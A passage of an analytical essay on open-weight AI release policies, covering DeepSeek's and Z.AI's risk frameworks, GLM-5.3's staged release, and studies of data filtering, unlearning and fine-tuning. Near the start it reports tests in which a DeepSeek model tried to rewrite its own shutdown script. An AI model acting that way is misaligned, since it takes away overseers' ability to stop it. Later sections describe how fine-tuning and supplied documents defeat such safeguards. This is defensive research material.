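DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception) and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore face the strictest conditions if it is unusually good in one area, such as attacking computer networks.

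The level depends on how the model compares with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models. The table combines the accounts in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
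| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is an outcome the developer considers unacceptable. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L3, DeepSeek must show that the risk remaining after its precautions is some distance short of the red line.

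DeepSeek gives separate approval for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so it can offer the model on its website while keeping the weights private. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

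DeepSeek tests a model in all four areas with its filters off before publishing the weights, because people who download the model don't get those filters. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

Testing a model without its filters covers only part of what a downloader can do. Neither ChinaTechNews nor TechNode mentions DeepSeek training the model further to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model that would gain a dangerous ability only after a month of fine-tuning could appear safe in a test without filters. DeepSeek could still catch such a model in the red-line analysis if it counted later fine-tuning as part of the remaining risk, but L1 models do not need that analysis.

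The policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so. The distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose behaviour the developer controls, but less reassuring for open weights, because a user can change the model's tendencies by fine-tuning it.

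### Why open weights might cross a threshold sooner

Z.AI and Concordia AI deal with later changes more directly. Tse and colleagues base their lower threshold for open-weight models on four "dimensions" of risk.

The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight. For an open-weight model, that may be a hospital or a criminal's server. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as an attacker, a careless operator or the model itself. Publishing the weights makes the model available to every kind of actor at once.

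The enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards. For open weights, this includes what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues pay particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, which determine whether a harmful plan can succeed.

The last dimension, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can add to resilience by checking orders for dangerous sequences. A threshold is crossed when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb.

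A downloadable model might cross the threshold while a model with the same biology score, hosted behind filters, stays below it. If every DNA supplier began screening its orders, the downloadable model might fall below the threshold too. Open weights can also increase resilience by helping defenders.

This is a sensible account of why one test score can mean different things, but it is hard to apply. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement and give no formula or weights for the four dimensions. A developer that wants to publish could assume high resilience, which is probably the hardest of the four to measure. Tse and colleagues also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", although people worldwide can download the same file. A country where DNA suppliers screen every order gains little protection from that screening if an attacker can buy elsewhere.

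### Green, yellow and red zones

The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, and the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation. Tse and colleagues apply this condition to altered copies too, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. A model with a nearly complete capability should therefore not be green if someone could plausibly complete that capability and make the model too dangerous.

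A model is in the red zone once it has crossed a red line, and the developer then suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If the developer discovers that the model crossed a red line only after publication, it has to rely on others, such as the sites that host copies and the people who defend likely targets.

In the yellow zone between them, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. Developers can't filter or monitor use once the weights have been downloaded, so Tse and colleagues suggest delaying or limiting their spread through a staged release, access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or hosting the model while deciding whether to publish.

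It is less clear what would move a yellow model to green. Developers could add more safety training, but Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can often undo it and that the tests used to assess it can overstate its durability. Waiting could help if defenders use the time to repair the weaknesses that the model would exploit. Otherwise the model will be about as dangerous after the delay as before it.

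### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as their practical example of a staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026, three months before it published the framework, but held back the weights until 28 August. In the model card, quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI wrote that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack.

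Accounts of the first stage differ slightly. Tse and colleagues write that security partners tested the model before the API opened. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) likewise described a limited release to trusted partners four days after the announcement. But My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.AI offered the model through its coding products and API from the start. The partners may have begun testing before the announcement. Either way, the public stage lasted two weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2.

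Two weeks gave defenders little time to repair known flaws. Z.AI and Chinese security teams had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects with the company's AI systems. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of them and was still notifying the projects affected by the rest. Many of the flaws may have remained unrepaired when the weights came out.

GLM-5.3 is also a good example of how far a model can be from its limit. Z.AI built it on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and got the improvement from more extensive training afterwards. These are the company's own results:

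| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed within the two-hour budget | 29 | 105 |

A developer that assessed GLM-5.2 by its ExploitBench score alone would have needed a margin of 30 percentage points to allow for this improvement. The model was much further behind at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and further training closed much of the gap in exploitation. Few outsiders could have matched the data and computing power Z.AI used for that training. However, Tse and colleagues want developers to allow for well-resourced actors, and Z.AI was surprised by its own result, which suggests that a developer may not predict the necessary margin well.

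Soon after the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards and that simple methods got past those it had in well over half of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in the argument for hosted models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the analysis acknowledges that defenders can also benefit from it.

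If the criticism is right, the two weeks of further evaluation and safety work did not produce lasting protection, which is what one would expect from Tse and colleagues' own warnings about safety training. They don't say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged to, so the example shows the order of steps in a staged release more clearly than how to decide whether the last step is safe.

Z.AI kept one form of control. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, the licence requires some companies that offer the model as a service to pass a Z.AI security review if their revenue exceeds a certain amount. This gives Z.AI some influence over large, law-abiding hosts but will not stop an attacker who ignores the licence.

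### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is a set level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A relative threshold depends on how a model compares with other models. DeepSeek uses relative levels to decide how closely to examine a model, then compares L2 and L3 models with red lines that are meant to be fixed.

Relative levels are easier to apply because a developer can run the same test on its own model and two others without first deciding which score means that a novice could build a weapon. The comparison also roughly indicates marginal risk.

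But the classification can depend heavily on the choice of test and reference model. If GLM-5.3 had been DeepSeek's own model, for example, DeepSeek might have classified it as L3 or L2 depending on the test. Z.AI reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the hosted models Claude Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), which would make it L3. KIberblick notes that it was behind both at exploiting flaws, which would make it L2.

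A comparison with Claude Mythos Preview gives a third answer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so a tester could not confidently place GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. It is also doubtful whether Mythos Preview should count as a reference, since Anthropic never offered it to the public. These choices matter because DeepSeek's published conditions require a documented safety margin at L3 but not at L2.

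The L2 range may also include the danger point. Developers can host models that would be too dangerous to release as open weights, because they can filter and monitor their use. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and still offered it as a service. An open-weight model slightly less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol would be only L2 but could still be above the High threshold. DeepSeek would then have to identify the danger in the red-line analysis, without the explicit demand for a margin.

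Another weakness of L1 is that the number of people who can misuse a model depends on more than its capability. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights, and KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for running it. A new model that was almost as capable but ran on an ordinary computer would be L1 by this comparison, even though many more people could misuse it. The same is true of a weaker model that is cheaper to fine-tune.

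Relative levels can also be too strict, because when every existing model is bad at something, the best of them may still be harmless. An L3 model in such a field would need a committee's approval and a documented margin, although it should be easy to show that the margin is large.

A fixed threshold avoids most of these problems, but it requires developers to agree on what counts as dangerous, and it can block the release of a model that adds nothing to what people already have. Meta tried to combine the two ideas in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The framework described catastrophic scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and Meta based its limits on how much a model would help someone carry one out. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If a model would give significant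 help towards a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out, Meta would not release it until the company had reduced the risk.

Meta's rule thus covered some nearly complete capabilities, since significant help was enough to block a release even when the model could not enable a user to carry out a whole scenario. The scenarios were fixed, but the word "uniquely" required a comparison with what people could do by other means. Like DeepSeek, Meta left much to judgement, because it set no test score for "significant".

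### How small increases add up

OpenAI's researchers warned that each developer could truthfully claim to add little risk while open-weight models as a group became dangerous. Fine-tuning brings this problem on sooner, as a hypothetical series shows.

Suppose a score of 70 on a biology test marks the red line, and the strongest open-weight model scores 60. Four developers each follow the rule that a new model may score at most 3 points more than the strongest one already available. Anyone who fine-tunes one of these models can add another 4 points to its score.

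| Release | Strongest open-weight model before it | New model | Increase | New model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 63 | 3 | 67 |
| B | 63 | 65 | 2 | 69 |
| C | 65 | 68 | 3 | 72 |
| D | 68 | 71 | 3 | 75 |

All four pass the relative test, but together they raise the score by 11 points. Model D is over the red line as released, though users can already get past it with model C. A developer that waits for an unmodified model to score 70 therefore notices the problem one release too late.

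DeepSeek's policy would offer some protection here. Each of the four models is better than the strongest open-weight model at the time, so each would be at least L2 and need a red-line analysis. If all four developers did this analysis and kept the red line at 70, they would withhold model D, and also model C if they counted fine-tuning.

The protection fails if even one developer has no such rule, because that developer's releases can loosen the rule for the others. Before the release of D, a model that scored 70 would have been at least L2. Afterwards it is L1, because a stronger model is available, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary safety assessment. Some of the harm would already have been done by then, but the second model may add to it by being cheaper to run or easier to improve.

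One remedy is to measure increases from a fixed date. If all four developers had compared their models with the original score of 60 and kept the 3-point limit, only model A would have passed. A fixed baseline would eventually block harmless models too, unless someone revised it, and each revision would require deciding again how much risk is acceptable.

Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined trend has changed the appropriate threshold. They don't say who should review the trend across several competing companies. A single developer has no control over the first eight points, even if it refuses to add the last few.

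### Size of the margin and who checks it

DeepSeek has not said how large its safety margin must be. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and the Bulgarian report quotes DeepSeek as basing its red lines mainly on such judgement and on an emerging international discussion. This is understandable, since Anthropic dropped its own numerical margin after failing to justify the figure. However, two committees could follow DeepSeek's rule and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

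The margin for open weights should probably be much larger than for a hosted model. At the earlier example's invented rate of 10% a month, better fine-tuning and tools require a margin of about 1.3 for a hosted model tested every three months. Published weights would need a margin of 1.1²⁴, or nearly 10, to stay below the red line for two years. That figure doesn't account for a company adding a large training run of its own, as Z.AI did with the base model of GLM-5.2.

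DeepSeek's ethics committee decides whether an L2 or L3 model has met the conditions. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as security, law, policy and product, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them. These are useful precautions against a rushed decision, but the committee is still part of the company, and some of its members may come from teams that benefit from a release.

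Tse and colleagues go further for the most capable models. They recommend a third-party audit, with full access to the weights, when an open-weight release would be more capable than the leading hosted models. For a model that only matches the leading hosted ones, they ask for standardised tests and shared safety guidance. By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 was roughly in the second group, so their proposal would not require an outside audit.

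DeepSeek plans to state in each future model card which risks it evaluated and why it published the weights, but it has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Readers may therefore learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient without learning how large it was or how the company measured it. METR had a similar problem with gpt-oss.

Press reactions were cautious. Liu writes that it is unclear whether AI companies will keep rules they set for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. ChinaTechNews expects that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may still have to test DeepSeek's models before using them in high-risk applications. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not yet closed any model. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, so it could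 change the conditions for withholding a model before ever applying them.

If DeepSeek published the tests and reference models it used to assign each level, anyone could check part of its decision by downloading the new model and repeating the comparison with other open-weight models. Any mistake would be found too late to stop that release, but finding it could still influence the next one.

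## Leaving out what a user would need to finish the capability

If an open-weight model comes too close to a red line, its developer can withhold the weights, or try to make the dangerous capability so expensive to finish that releasing the weights becomes acceptable.

Developers have three main ways to make a dangerous capability more expensive to finish. They can remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, keep it out of the training data, or train the model so that later fine-tuning works badly. Researchers test all three in much the same way, by fine-tuning the protected model on the subject it is supposed not to know and recording how much training restores the ability. This is close to a direct measure of the cost of finishing the capability, although researchers usually report an amount of training rather than a sum of money.

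### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals towards a random pattern when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and is designed to leave them unchanged for other text. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the signals in a similar way. A developer can apply either method without repeating the original training.

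*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing protections of this kind. Each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of text. In the paper's own tests, even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, so a user with no interest in weapons could restore the knowledge by accident.

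This is probably because unlearning mostly hides what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities while leaving them in place. An unlearned model is therefore more like one that refuses to answer than one that doesn't know.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data might give better protection than training the model to withhold it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

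The filter worked in two stages. The researchers compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on biology that people could use for good or harm. They treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect, which covered about 8% of the main training data. In the stricter version of the filter, they discarded every suspect document. In the milder version, a small language model checked the suspect documents in the last part of the training data and restored those it classified as harmless. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

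The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests outside biology, including general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

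The filtered models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on threat-related scientific text through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as the models protected after training withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not bring back any of the knowledge.

That is a large improvement, but the attack was still cheap. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take this as roughly the training needed to undo the filter and estimate that it would cost less than $100. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted any capability a user could add for less than 1% of the training cost, so it would have treated such a model as having the capability even before the attack.

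The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. Maiwald and colleagues point out that attackers may not have it, and that some could not fine-tune a language model at all. If the missing text is hard to find, collecting it may cost far more than the computing. The filter's protection therefore depends a good deal on whether the removed documents can still be easily downloaded.

### Supplying the missing information at the time of use

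A user may be able to give the model the missing information as text instead of training it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with the help of another language model, and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filter removes facts about a subject but leaves the general ability to read a text and use what it contains, which is most of what makes the model useful.

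Anyone with the weights can connect the model to a search engine. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be dangerous, a good part of its improvement in biology came from learning to browse better. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases because a person could use the same search engine directly. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the hard part may be finding the relevant passages among thousands and working out how they fit together.

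Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstract, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination resisted several kinds of attack better than either method alone. However, no model they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be an advantage. The developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a restricted library only for users it trusts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest a related arrangement, giving the public the filtered model and trusted users a version with the missing material trained back in. They expect this retraining to be reasonably efficient for the developer but "quite expensive for an adversary", though it evidently isn't expensive for an adversary when the model is the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

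### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer can also try to make fine-tuning less effective. In one family of methods, the developer plays the attacker during training, disturbing the model in ways meant to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then adjusting the weights so that the disturbance no longer works. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR, the best-known of these methods, because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

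The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had another language model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors in them, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often even raised the model's score. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the model guess.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler idea. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because small models can learn a measurable amount of it.

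The table shows how much medical text the largest model (about 1 billion weights) needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Protection | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering only the medical words within documents | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
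| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The suppressed model was only slightly worse at general text than an unfiltered one. It lost more in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, though filtering alone caused most of that loss.

Even after a 20-fold increase, the fine-tuning takes only 2.09 million tokens, about as much text as 15 novels. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, one H100 chip could do the training in under a minute. But suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. It required 3 times as much fine-tuning in a model with 113 million weights and 20 times as much in the largest, even though the researchers suppressed medicine more gently there. If the ratio kept growing, it could become a real obstacle in models hundreds of times larger, but results from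 four small models can't show whether it would.

### Models of proteins and genomes

Some models are trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary language, and their developers have used filtering the training data as the main safeguard. Evo 2, the genome model mentioned earlier, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

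Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral data excluded from its original training improved some of its abilities. Maiwald and colleagues observe that this doesn't show how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. To find this out for protein models, they trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

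As intended, the filter initially made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

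The largest filtered model also improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. It made up 63% of its original deficit in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. An unfiltered model given the same data improved too and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect. But a user can regain part of an ability without obtaining anything the developer removed.

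Encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues found that the models needed data from a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting its sequences, and did not readily generalize from other families. Restricting access to the data could therefore protect a model whose weights are public. It would do little for viral sequences already in public databases, which include most of those relevant to their study. They also caution that they measured skill at predicting proteins rather than an ability to cause harm.

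### Would filters hold better in larger models?

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the largest in any of these experiments, but they have less than a hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.3, which has 744 billion. Training on each token takes more compute in a larger model, so undoing a filter should take more compute too. It is less clear whether larger models also need more tokens. They did in the protein study, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests of filtering alone, the number of tokens needed fell slightly as the models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million.

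Undoing the filter cost at most $79 for the protein model with 3 billion weights. As a rough extrapolation, the cost at 744 billion weights would be about $20,000 if it rose in proportion to size, or nearly $5 million if it rose with the square of the size. The growth measured between 150 million and 3 billion weights was between these two rates. Under a rule with a $1 million budget, the same filter could therefore count as nearly worthless or as a solid barrier, depending on a trend that researchers have measured only in much smaller models of a different kind.

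Developers of larger models do filter their data, but they give little evidence about it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements by leading developers and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the effect.

### Reduced offensive ability at Tencent and Alibaba

Two large Chinese companies used this approach to limit their models' ability to help with computer attacks in November 2026. Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and said that the model's cybersecurity training used only defensive material. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the model learned to identify software flaws and help fix them. A shorter Reuters report with the same title lists the topics Tencent filtered out: writing attack code, reverse engineering (working out how a finished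 program operates) and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it gave more help with breaking into software. The company promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. Tencent had already published the weights of a preview version. If the preview was trained on the material that Tencent later removed, an attacker could use the preview instead.

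Alibaba followed on 16 November with Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company removed data meant to improve attacks and kept data for finding, checking and repairing flaws. Alibaba says its internal experts found the model much better at defensive tasks and better protected against offensive use. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that no independent party has verified these results.

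Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, so its data filtering does not yet have to withstand fine-tuning by outsiders. The company plans to release smaller open-weight models in the same series, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Those models would test the method better if Alibaba filters their data the same way.

Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link these releases and a similar one by Moonshot AI to a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI that can carry out serious attacks. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

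The companies report what they removed and how the finished models behaved, but not how much fine-tuning would restore the offensive skills, which determines whether publishing the weights is safe.

### Why cyber skill is harder to leave out

A filter works best when the dangerous ability depends on particular facts that appear in recognisable documents. Details about a virus are often of this kind, because a model cannot deduce them from unrelated text and the papers that contain them tend to use a specialised vocabulary. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues more generally that simple filters remove specific facts or historical events more easily than abstract concepts. It warns that governments could use the same filters to suppress information they dislike.

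Attacking a computer depends much more on general skill. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it behaves unexpectedly, write a program that exploits this, and debug it. Ordinary software developers do nearly all of these things every day, so a company that removed every document that teaches these skills would end up with a model that can't program. The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss are consistent with this. Poor time management and giving up too early held the model back in cybersecurity, and a filter for hacking documents wouldn't target either weakness.

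Defenders and attackers also need much of the same knowledge. A programmer repairing a flaw needs to understand how someone could exploit it, and often writes a small attack to confirm that the repair works. Security teams use reverse engineering to study malicious software and penetration testing to find weaknesses before intruders do. Tencent's filter therefore removes material that many defenders would want. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that models with strong cyber skills can greatly help both defenders and hackers.

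A model designed only for defense, able to find flaws but not exploit them, may still have a nearly complete offensive capability. GLM-5.3's predecessor was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which is roughly the profile that Tencent and Alibaba are aiming for. Further training closed much of that gap in GLM-5.3.

An attacker may not need the documents that a filter removed, because a model can also learn by trial and error from exercises that the attacker sets up. This is much quicker for hacking than for laboratory biology. Filtering in cybersecurity may therefore slow down attackers who lack the expertise to build good exercises, but it cannot prevent a model from learning to hack through them.

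### Evidence for a higher release threshold

Tse and colleagues want to restrict open-weight models at a lower capability threshold than hosted ones, partly because users can fine-tune open-weight models. A filter that made fine-tuning much less effective would weaken that reason, and the developer could fairly ask to release a more capable model.

A filtered model's score on release day doesn't show whether the filter has left out what a user would need to finish the capability. In the earlier example, a model must stay below 60 after fine-tuning, which normally adds 15 points, so the developer releases nothing above 45. If a filter lowers one model's score to 30 but the same amount of fine-tuning brings it back to 60, the filter has doubled the gain from fine-tuning and left the final danger unchanged. A second filtered model that starts at 50 and reaches only 55 is safer to release, even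 though it scores higher on release day.

The developer therefore has to show how capable the model becomes after a serious attempt to restore the ability. The attempt should use the whole budget in the release rule, because an attack using $50 of computing is weak evidence of what a company with $1 million could do. The testers should also be free to supply documents and tools while the model is running, since that combination defeated every protection in *Deep Ignorance*, and to train on related data that the filter allowed. The tests should include realistic tasks, because multiple-choice questions are too weak.

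The result would be easier to interpret if the developer also trained an unfiltered version of the same model, so that testers could measure how much work the filter adds. This is expensive at full size, but training filtered and unfiltered pairs at several smaller sizes would at least show whether the added work increases with size. The developer should also estimate the cost of the missing data separately from the cost of computing. A filter that removes material that is secret or expensive to produce deserves more credit than one that removes papers in a public archive, but only until someone posts a good collection of that material.

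Outside testers matter more here than in an ordinary evaluation, because only the developer knows what it removed. They need the weights, a description of the filter and enough time to try to defeat it, but they don't need to see the dangerous material. They should assume an attacker who is capable and likely to publish the altered copy of the model.

None of the filters described here has met this standard, though the case for a higher threshold comes closest to meeting it for biological knowledge that is both specialised and hard to obtain. For cyber skill, developers have yet to show that leaving out offensive material makes the capability harder to finish by any particular amount, so a model like Hy4 should face the same threshold as an unfiltered one. Filtering is still worth doing, because it costs the developer little and stops people who would not bother to retrain a model.

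## Fine-tuning services, tools and responsibility for modified models

Tencent and Alibaba tried to make a dangerous capability harder to finish by changing what went into the model. But someone who wants to finish it also needs training examples, software and computing power, plus somewhere to publish the result if others are to use it. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that lawmakers are wrong to treat a model as either open or closed, because its weights, data and computing power can each be open or closed separately. A company or government could therefore leave a base model available and restrict other things needed to finish the capability.

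### Fine-tuning as a service

The customer of a fine-tuning service chooses a base model and uploads a file of examples, typically requests paired with the answers the customer wants. The developer's software trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can then send requests to that copy. A law firm might upload 2,000 contracts with its lawyers' summaries and get a model that summarises contracts in the same style. The firm never receives the weights, so it cannot pass them on.

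Before accepting a customer, the developer can check who the customer is and what the model is for, and offer sensitive kinds of training only to vetted laboratories or security firms. It can then run the uploaded examples through a filter and have staff review anything suspicious. After training, it can test the altered model before letting the customer use it. Once the model is in use, the developer can monitor requests and answers, as with any hosted model, and delete the altered copy if something goes wrong.

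Testing the altered model is the most informative of these checks because it measures the ability directly. The developer already knows how the base model scores, so it can see how much the training added. If the threshold is 60 and a job raises a biology score from 45 to 58, someone should review the model before the customer gets access to it. A service that runs thousands of small jobs cannot afford to have biologists examine each one, so it would have to reserve thorough tests for large jobs and sensitive subjects.

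Researchers have shown that such screening is imperfect, and Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting downloads therefore addresses only one way to make dangerous changes to a model. A fine-tuning service is still less risky than releasing the weights, because the developer can suspend it the same day it finds a weakness and no customer has a copy of the weights.

Refusing a fine-tuning job achieves little if the customer can use the same examples to fine-tune an equally capable open-weight model. Screening is most valuable when the hosted model is much more capable than any model people can download.

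### Is cheaper fine-tuning itself a hazard?

People who already have the weights don't need a service, and published research keeps making fine-tuning cheaper for them. Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that this research may itself be dangerous. They start from a standard way of breaking down risk:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and how common the sources of harm are. Exposure is how much people come into contact with them, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer when they do. Chan and colleagues argue only that cheaper fine-tuning increases hazard.

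Chan and colleagues give the example of small groups that want to carry out chemical attacks. Each group weighs what it hopes to gain against the effort and risk of an attack. A better training method does not change the gain, which depends on the group's motives, but it reduces the effort if the group can fine-tune a model to coach it. An attack then becomes worthwhile for some groups for which it was not before. States can use the same methods to watch for attacks and deter them, which makes attacks harder and riskier, but Chan and colleagues judge that the attackers gain more. They did not think the models of 2023 were much help with chemical weapons, so their argument was about later models.

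They also worry that methods for sharing the cost of training will produce more capable models that need checking. A thorough check takes experts, money and time, and is hard to demand from a loose group of contributors who may be anonymous.

A cheaper fine-tuning method increases the number of actors able to finish a capability (N in the earlier formula for added harm) for every open-weight model at once, even if developers release nothing new. LoRA, a widely used technique, reduced the number of weights that had to be trained in GPT-3 about 10,000-fold, apparently without making the result worse.

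The usual reply is that the same tools also do a great deal of good, and Chan and colleagues accept much of this argument. Academic laboratories need cheap fine-tuning to study how models work. One group used it to show that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". A large company is unlikely to build versions of its model for hundreds of minority languages, but speakers of those languages can fine-tune their own. Security teams can train models to find flaws in their own software. Chan and colleagues add that wide access may keep rich companies and states from being the only ones able to adapt powerful models.

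This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants to restrict general training methods. Nearly everyone who uses LoRA has a harmless purpose, and nobody could withdraw the technique now. Chan and colleagues themselves emphasize developing protections that survive fine-tuning.

Training data is a better thing to restrict. A well-organised collection of examples for one dangerous skill has few other uses and supplies what a nearly complete capability lacks. The protein experiments support this. The case for restricting examples of computer attacks is weaker, because defenders want many of the same examples.

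### Hosting altered copies

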